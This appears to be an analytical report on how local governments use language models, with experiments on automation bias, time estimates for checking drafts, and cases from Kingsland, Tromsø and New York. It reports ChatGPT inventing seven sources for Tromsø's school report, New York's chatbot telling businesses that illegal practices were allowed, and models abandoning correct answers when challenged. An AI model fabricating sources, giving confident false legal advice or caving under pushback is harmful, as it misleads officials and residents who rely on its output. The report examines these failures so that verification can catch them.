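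Participants checked citations on 193 (9.8 percent) of the 1,976 answers that had them. "Checking" meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so the share who opened the page and found the relevant passage may have been much smaller. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues' interpretation is that people checked answers they already doubted. This may be right, so the lower ratings don't show that checking reduced trust. Participants who had checked a random link trusted the chatbot's next answers no less than before.

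These were paid volunteers with nothing at stake, so 9.8 percent isn't an estimate for planners. But effort probably matters for professionals too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A link to the exact paragraph of section 8 is therefore likely to get more use than a link to the whole Climate Act.

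### Public-service staff and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Experiments on government algorithms from before ChatGPT didn't always find it. In two of these experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance, whatever its source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. People may likewise check a figure less carefully when it fits what they already believe.

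*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on chatbots. The researchers tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Like a planner at the counter, a caseworker has to work out what complicated rules mean for a particular person. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. Of the caseworkers, 31 had no help and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance to control how many were right.

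| Suggestions | Share of suggestions that were right | Share of caseworkers' answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers were much more accurate with correct suggestions and much less accurate with wrong ones. On the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38 percent right without help, 73 percent with a correct suggestion and 18.5 percent with a wrong one. On the easy questions, they got at least three-quarters right without help, and a wrong suggestion cut that accuracy by about two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain. Still, many caseworkers apparently gave up correct answers they would have given on their own.

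The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those with the best suggestions got 76 percent right, but would have got at least 96 percent right by copying every suggestion. A human reviewer can therefore add errors as well as remove them. The caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), so they couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones.

However, the experiment tested review from memory. Gosciak and colleagues asked caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, and the caseworkers typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. The results are a reason to worry about a planner who reads a draft, finds it plausible and signs it. A planner who checks the draft against the Climate Act should do much better, though the team is still studying whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy.

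Officials' opinions of a tool are also a poor guide to its value. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. A language model suggested follow-up questions for claimants and employers, which the officials could edit or delete. Officials who used the model rated it highly, and their results looked much better than those in historical records. But officials in the same trial who worked without it did equally good work just as quickly. An agency that had relied on staff opinion and a comparison with past cases would have wrongly credited the model with the improvement.

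There is less evidence about people who design policy with AI. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* names automation bias among civil servants as a possible risk of using AI this way and calls for more research.

### Can human review make matters worse?

Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people can't reliably do the checking that oversight policies assign to them. He argues that the policies then legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can adopt one and point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a junior employee instead of the agency or the vendor.

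Eastmere's council could buy an assistant that gets 8 percent of its figures wrong, tell a planner to "review all output", and consider the problem solved. If the wrong baseline year then reached the bylaw, the council would blame the planner for missing it, and nobody would ask why the council had bought the assistant or how much time the planner had for the review.

Hindi (2025), in *Can having human reviewer make algorithms fairer*, quotes Green as saying that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule. He also asks why people who are bad at making statistical predictions should be good at evaluating them.

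Green's argument seems to apply better to forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or how much free buses will reduce car traffic, than to facts a planner can look up, such as the baseline year. Many of the figures in a climate plan can be looked up, and evidence that people are poor judges of predictions has little bearing on whether they can compare a number with a source.

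Who does the checking also matters. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies of such experts that did find it found much weaker effects. (The count is slightly unreliable, because the list of nine includes one study twice and the groups add up to ten.)

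*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. On easy identification tasks, the odds that a West Point participant followed wrong AI advice were about 0.39 times those for a member of the public (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.19 to 0.81). The comparison can't show whether training made the difference, since the academy also selects its students.

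Expertise alone isn't enough to catch errors, though. Gosciak's caseworkers had an average of four years' experience, but wrong suggestions still misled them. They lacked sources and spent little time on each question. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice, while being accountable for a decision reduced automation bias.

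Reviewers also need the authority to reject a draft. RTPI members have some protection because their code forbids them to endorse statements that contradict their genuine professional opinion. But a planner who finds a wrong baseline year the day before the council votes also needs a manager who will postpone the vote. The reviewer's authority plausibly matters, but none of these experiments varied it.

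Green would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they use it. A planning office could produce some of that evidence with little effort. It could insert ten known errors into a draft, give the draft to its usual reviewers, count how many they find, and then remove the errors. If the reviewers found four, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. That estimate is rough, but it would be enough to show that review doesn't catch everything.

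### Five hours for sixty figures

If it takes five minutes to look up a figure, checking all 60 figures in Eastmere's draft takes five hours. At the same rate, checking a research report with 200 citations would take nearly 17 hours.

The table compares this with methods that take less work. As in the earlier example, 8 percent of the figures are wrong, and the flag marks 60 percent of the wrong figures and 10 percent of the right ones. The table assumes that eight key figures, such as the baseline year and the cost per tonne, determine the budget and the bylaw. The random sample consists of ten other figures, all of them unflagged in the last row. For simplicity, the table also assumes that checking a wrong figure always reveals the error.

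| What the planner checks | Figures | Time | Errors found | Errors left in the 8 key figures | Errors left in the other 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | 5 h | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged figures | 8.4 | 42 min | 2.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Key figures and a random sample | 18 | 1 h 30 min | 1.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Key figures, flagged figures and a random sample | 25.3 | 2 h 6 min | 3.5 | 0 | 1.3 |

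Checking only the flagged figures finds the most errors per hour but leaves a 23 percent chance that at least one key figure is still wrong. Checking the key figures and a random sample takes twice as long and finds half as many errors, yet it is the better choice for Eastmere, where the wrong baseline year was expensive. It also fits the RTPI's principle that reasonable steps depend on what the information is for.

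The random sample finds few errors itself. Its purpose is to show whether the planner can leave the remaining figures unchecked. If $k$ of $N$ figures are wrong, a random sample of $s$ figures contains at least one error with probability

$$1-\binom{N-k}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}.$$

If ten of the other 52 figures are wrong, a planner who checks a sample of ten has a 91 percent chance of finding at least one error. If four are wrong, the chance is 59 percent. A planner who checks every figure only after finding an error in the sample will therefore usually catch a draft with many errors, but will fairly often miss the errors in a draft with only a few.

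The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors' professional standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), took effect on 9 March 2026. According to its *Key elements of the professional standard*, firms need a policy on how human judgement interacts with AI, for instance through regular monitoring or "dip-samples" of AI output.

People miss some errors even when they look for them. A planner who checks carefully using the method in the last row would find 73 percent of the errors in about two hours. One who rushes through all 60 figures could find fewer.

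For a plan that a council adopts every few years, though, five hours is not much time, and the office should check everything, starting with the key figures. Sampling makes more sense for work that arrives every day, such as answers to residents' questions. The five minutes is also only an average. A direct link to section 8 might cut the time for the baseline year to one minute, while finding out whether an emissions total includes imported electricity could take several phone calls.

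The caseworkers did far better on easy questions when they hadn't seen a wrong suggestion, which suggests that a second planner should look up key figures, such as the baseline year in section 8, before seeing the draft. Asking the model whether it is sure is no substitute, since models often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them.

### Who bears the costs

Suppose the planner has checked the whole draft and corrected every error. Eastmere now needs €30 million to cut its emissions by 100,000 tonnes a year. The council could charge each of Eastmere's 12,000 households €2,500, or it could introduce a property levy under which the wealthiest fifth pays half. Under the levy, those 2,400 households would pay €6,250 each and the others about €1,560 each. Since both options raise the same amount and pay for the same cut, the planner can check the arithmetic but can't determine from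 any source which option is fair.

A model's draft can answer this question without anyone noticing. For example, a model might rank home insulation projects by cost per tonne of emissions avoided. Large detached houses could come first because they lose a lot of heat, and most of the subsidies would then go to people who can afford large houses. A reviewer who checked the cost and emissions figures would find no errors.

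The RTPI's note on accuracy warns that planners often present opinions as facts, for example by stating that a proposal will have no adverse effect on a location. Members should label such statements as professional opinion and explain their reasons. Language models write opinions and facts in the same confident tone, so a reviewer should check whether any source could prove each sentence wrong. For example, "Large houses should come first" is an opinion even if the figures behind it are good, because no source could prove it wrong.

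Slade, in *What Aristotle tells us about AI and the planning profession*, argues that planning derives its legitimacy from pursuing a public interest that is subjective and changes over time. The RTPI also insists on planners' own judgement in *AI tool for planning must support not replace planners’ discretion*. But as a professional body, it has an interest in defending its members' discretion, and planners have no special authority to decide who should pay for a town's heat pumps. In Eastmere, that is the council's job. The draft should give councillors both ways of raising the €30 million, with the cost to each group of households, so that residents know what their representatives voted for.

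## Cases from governments that used language models

Eastmere's wrong baseline year became law because nobody compared it with section 8. Something similar happened in Kingsland, a real city of about 20,000 people in Georgia, USA. The city manager has released the chats in which ChatGPT drafted Kingsland's law.

### Kingsland's data centre ordinance

Lee Spell has managed the city of Kingsland, Georgia, since 2014. The city has few staff, so he often does work that a bigger city would give to an in-house lawyer, grant writer or communications officer. In late 2025 he began to hear talk of a data centre, but Kingsland had no building standards for one. He found proposed rules from DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and on 23 December he gave them to ChatGPT with the prompt "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." A draft appeared in under a minute,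 Transformer reports. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final text, including the preamble and the standards for water, noise and generator tests.

Borrowing another government's rules is a reasonable way to start, and small towns do it with or without AI. But those rules don't cover Kingsland's zoning, so the person or model adapting them has to get the names of the local districts elsewhere.

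The council adopted the ordinance on 9 March 2026, 76 days after the prompt, by three votes to none with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member praised the work and admitted to not knowing who had put it together.

The ordinance restricted data centres of more than 100,000 square feet to light and heavy industrial zones, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. The error is easy to miss because many cities do have one. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) repeated "Light/Heavy Industrial" in its summary of the ordinance without comment.

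In practice, the error left light industrial land as the only place where the largest data centres could go, so a councillor who expected them to go in a separate heavy industrial zone would have been mistaken. Eleven days after the vote, the businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres to light industrial for an industrial park that could include data centres.

Another clause let the city manager waive the requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water instead of constantly drawing more. News4JAX lists the requirement but not the waiver, so a resident relying on that summary would have thought the rule was stricter than it was. The clause is a policy choice, so no source could prove it wrong. The council has to decide whether one official should have that power, and it can only do so if members notice the clause.

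The most serious problem was that Kingsland passed the ordinance without the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell learned about this in April, during a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a river conservation group. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". He maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. News4JAX reports that he apologised in the city's public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight", but the notice left open whether further steps "could have or should have been taken".

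Tovey withdrew his request in early May, after the commander of a nearby submarine base had urged the city to hold off. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reports that Spell was by then recommending a moratorium on data centres. The city proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days, with a vote on 11 May, nine weeks after its adoption. The council later rescinded it, according to Downing. Through lucky timing, Kingsland apparently never had to apply the faulty rules to a real project.

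### The water fees

Kingsland also used ChatGPT for an ordinance on backflow, the flow of used water from a building's pipes back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a fee resolution, then to write a staff guide. Spell answered "yes" each time, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later.

The package included a $25 annual registration fee. The city's water superintendent told Transformer's reporter that it should have been a one-time charge. Over ten years, a customer would pay $250 instead of $25. Downing adds that the superintendent didn't recognise another of the fees.

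This kind of error is hard to catch by checking sources. The council sets the fee, so the $25 became correct, in a sense, when the council approved it. Only someone who knew the intended fee, in this case a city employee, could see the mistake.

Here is where a check could have caught each error:

| Moment | Check | What it could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before Spell submitted the data centre draft | Look up each zoning district in Kingsland's code | The heavy industrial district |
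| Before the council scheduled the vote | Ask a lawyer which steps Georgia law requires | The missing hearing |
| At a public hearing | Let residents and groups such as Riverkeeper comment on the draft | The district and the waiver |
| At the vote | Ask who wrote the text and who compared it with the code | The district and the waiver |
| Before the city approved the backflow package | Show the fees to the water superintendent | Both fees |

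The first check takes the least effort. The hearing would probably have been the most valuable, because it brings in readers who have their own reasons to look closely. By skipping the hearing, the city broke, or came close to breaking, the procedure and lost its best chance of finding the other mistakes.

A better model might have helped. Spell used a free account, and OpenAI usually reserves its most advanced reasoning models for paying customers. Such a model might have responded with a question about which industrial districts Kingsland has, but somebody would still have had to tell it what the superintendent wanted to charge.

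Councillors can ask who checked a text only if they know that it needs checking. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance on stolen water meters. He presented it to his colleagues without changing a word or mentioning its origin, and they passed it. In Fulton County, Georgia, two commissioners clashed over AI before a meeting in September 2026, after one said that AI had fully or partly drafted some agenda items, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026). A dispute before the vote gives members a reason to read the items.

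### Seven sources in Tromsø

The municipal council of Tromsø, a city in northern Norway, decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools. On 18 February 2025 the administration published a proposal for new school and kindergarten arrangements for public comment, along with a report on the evidence. The report's section on research into school size and quality cited seven sources that did not exist.

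PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), which the municipality commissioned, reconstructs how the invented sources arose. Staff had ChatGPT summarise an existing text on school sizes, then asked it for sources. This is an extreme form of attaching citations afterwards, because the model had no documents to cite and made some up. The entries look convincing, with Norwegian surnames, years and established publishers such as Gyldendal and Universitetsforlaget. One is a supposed 2019 publication on kindergarten sizes from the research institute NOVA.

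Someone asked in a comment on the working draft whether AI had generated the sources, and the comment marked the right items. Looking up the seven titles would have taken 35 minutes, at five minutes each. But each writer was responsible for checking their own text, and nobody was responsible for the whole. The working group had started to check the reference list but hadn't finished when the deadline came, two days earlier than the group had expected. Most of the managers who had to read the documents received them on a Friday for a presentation on the Monday, and PwC judged that their review was too general to find such errors.

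Tromsø's AI policy of September 2024 required staff never to trust AI text and always to check it. The municipality announced the policy on its intranet but gave no training. The project's risk assessment listed 21 risks, from resistance in local communities to late population forecasts, but AI wasn't among them. PwC could not establish whether the policy was already in force when the staff asked ChatGPT for sources, but the timing probably made little difference.

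Staff at the local university found the problem when they looked up the references while writing a response to the consultation on behalf of the teacher training programme. The municipality heard about it on 27 March, 37 days after publication. By then it had held public meetings on the proposal. It stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal, and the director of the department responsible left her post, according to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*.

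PwC concluded that the invented sources had no effect on the proposal, because the council had already chosen fewer and larger schools in 2021. That is plausible for the general direction but less convincing for the details, since PwC also found it unclear what had decided the proposed arrangement, or how the administration had weighed the 2021 principles against each other. If nobody can reconstruct why a particular arrangement was chosen, it is hard to rule out that a research summary played a part. The sources could also have influenced the public. A parent who read that research supported larger schools might have seen no point in objecting.

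PwC based its conclusions on interviews and on documents it received, which it did not verify independently. The local newspaper that broke the story, iTromsø (2026), later won access to several hundred pages of chat logs, in the autumn of 2025, after a long dispute established that Norway's freedom of information law covers such logs. It reports that the logs show poor control over the use of ChatGPT. It also built its own AI detector, which found generic AI language without local analysis in central parts of the report. Detectors make mistakes, so the logs are the better evidence, but both suggest that the model affected more of the report than the seven sources.

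### Wrong answers from the city itself

New York City let business owners use a language model directly, without officials as intermediaries as in Kingsland and Tromsø, when it put a chatbot on its MyCity website in October 2023. The news site The Markup tested the chatbot and reported in March 2024 that it told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops they could refuse cash, all of which were illegal. The city kept the chatbot online at the time and pointed to a notice that its answers could be wrong.

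Local codes are hard for models to read, but these questions were simple. Each concerned a single citywide rule, and the city's own staff could have written the right answers in an afternoon. Testing a few dozen such questions before the launch would very likely have exposed the problem.

The notice protects the city more than the user. People ask a city's chatbot about the law because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell which replies need checking. They also have good reason to assume that a city knows its own rules.

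Wrong answers of this kind can create legal and enforcement problems for the government. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* describes a hypothetical resident who asks her city's chatbot whether she needs a permit for a small second home in her backyard, gets a wrong answer and builds it. The city then has to enforce the rule against someone who followed its advice. A tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The UNC School of Government points out that this ruling doesn't bind American courts. The case also concerned fares rather than zoning. Still, a planning office in Eastmere that wrongly told a homeowner to install a heat pump would find it awkward to order its removal.

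### Ordinary use, and a tool that saves time

These cases are a poor guide to the ordinary use of language models in government, most of which is routine. Journalists in Washington State requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities. Most of what they received was mundane, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Staff debugged code, formatted spreadsheets, summarised meeting notes and made emails sound friendlier. A mistake in such work usually does little harm, and the person using the model will often notice it.

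The reporter's summary of *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* for the Online Journalism Awards mentions that ChatGPT was used for policy documents and updates to comprehensive plans, which guide a city's long-term growth and land use. The logs show what staff asked and what ChatGPT answered, but not whether the answers were right or how much of them ended up in the plans.

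The British government's Extract tool is a more controlled application. It uses Google's Gemini model to turn old planning documents and maps, many of them scans, into digital data. In June 2025 the government reported that Extract took about three minutes per record in trials with several councils, compared with one to two hours by hand.

That figure measures time, not accuracy, and it compares the tool with the usual duration of the work instead of with a control group. In the Colorado trial with unemployment officials, a comparison with past cases made a useless tool look good. Here the time saved is probably too large for the choice of comparison to explain all of it. But a fair comparison would include the time spent checking the tool's output. If an officer needed ten minutes to lay each digital outline over the original map and correct it, a record would take 13 minutes, which would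 still save at least three-quarters of the usual time. Without the check, a misplaced boundary could put a house inside a conservation area on every map that used the data.

Extract has an advantage over a system that writes plans because the right answer is on the page in front of the officer, who doesn't have to search for the source or decide which of several documents applies. An assistant that copied the baseline year out of section 8 and displayed the original sentence next to it would have the same advantage. This advantage was missing in Kingsland, where the superintendent apparently knew the correct fee from memory.

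### What the failures have in common

| Case | Error | Who found it | How late | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsland, data centres | A zoning district that doesn't exist, and no public hearing | The hearing came up in a meeting with a conservation group | Weeks after the vote | A comparison with the code, and legal review |
| Kingsland, water fees | A yearly fee that should have been a single charge | The water superintendent, in an interview with a reporter | After the city approved it | Review by the department concerned |
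| Tromsø | Seven invented sources | University staff | 37 days after publication, before a decision | A person responsible for the references |
| New York | Wrong answers about existing laws | Journalists | About five months after the launch | Adequate tests on the city's own rules |

None of these errors required much expertise to find. A reviewer could have caught each one by checking a list of zoning districts, a library catalogue or a well-known city law, or by phoning the water department. In experiments on human checking, people often miss errors because they judge answers from memory, but these governments mostly missed them because nobody had the task of looking things up.

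Outsiders played a part in every discovery, including that of the fees, because the superintendent's objections came to light only after a reporter asked questions. This makes the timing of publication important. Tromsø published its report before the council decided anything, so the city lost a proposal and a good deal of trust after the university's discovery, but no law was affected. Kingsland showed its ordinance to the wider public only after it was in force. Public consultation sometimes works as a way to check references, and it works best when the city publishes its sources along with its conclusions. But it is slow and unreliable, so cities shouldn't depend on residents to do this checking.

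The Tromsø case also shows that the three safeguards developers propose can fail. The report had something like an evidence list, but the model had invented that part. A colleague's comment served as an uncertainty flag, and the working group began human verification but didn't finish it.

### Why publicised failures can't give an error rate

It is tempting to count cases like these and conclude that language models are, or aren't, too unreliable for government. The count can't support either conclusion. The expected number of failures that become public is

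$$F = N \times e \times q,$$

where $N$ is the number of documents that governments write with AI, $e$ is the share with a serious error, and $q$ is the chance that such an error is found and reported. Only $F$ is visible. Suppose the news reports ten failures among 100,000 documents. If one error in 100 becomes public, there were 1,000 errors and the error rate is 1 percent. If one in 1,000 becomes public, the rate is 10 percent. The same ten news stories fit both.

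The chance of discovery also depends on the kind of error. Suppose that 20 documents cite invented sources and 80 give real figures with the wrong year. If half of the invented sources and 5 percent of the wrong years become public, invented sources will make up 10 of the 14 known errors, or 71 percent, but only 20 percent of all errors. This may be why none of the four cases in the table involves a correct figure under the wrong definition, although such figures are common in emissions data. A reporter can prove in minutes that a book doesn't exist, but would need both inventories and more time to prove that a town mixed two accounting boundaries.

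Uneven access to records further distorts the evidence. Transformer's reporter filed more than 150 requests with more than 120 local governments for chats about drafting laws. Some refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Only Spell handed over everything, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Kingsland may therefore look worse than its neighbours mainly because its manager was more open than theirs. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that she sees public employees use AI output without reviewing it or adapting it to local conditions. She is well placed to notice this, but her observation doesn't show how common it is either.

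Dividing Kingsland's known errors by its 1,974 sessions would not give a useful error rate, because many of the sessions had nothing to do with laws, one ordinance can take several sessions, and nobody has checked the rest of the output for errors.

To measure an error rate, a reviewer has to choose the documents before knowing whether they contain errors. Kingsland would be a good place to start, because Transformer reports that ChatGPT probably wrote some or most of the language in a typical ordinance there from the last couple of years. A reviewer could check every district, fee and legal reference in all of these ordinances, and ask the relevant department about each amount. The reviewer should then do the same for ordinances from before November 2023, when Spell's chats begin. People also copy rules from other counties and forget to change the district names, so the older ordinances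 are needed to tell whether ChatGPT made Kingsland's laws worse.
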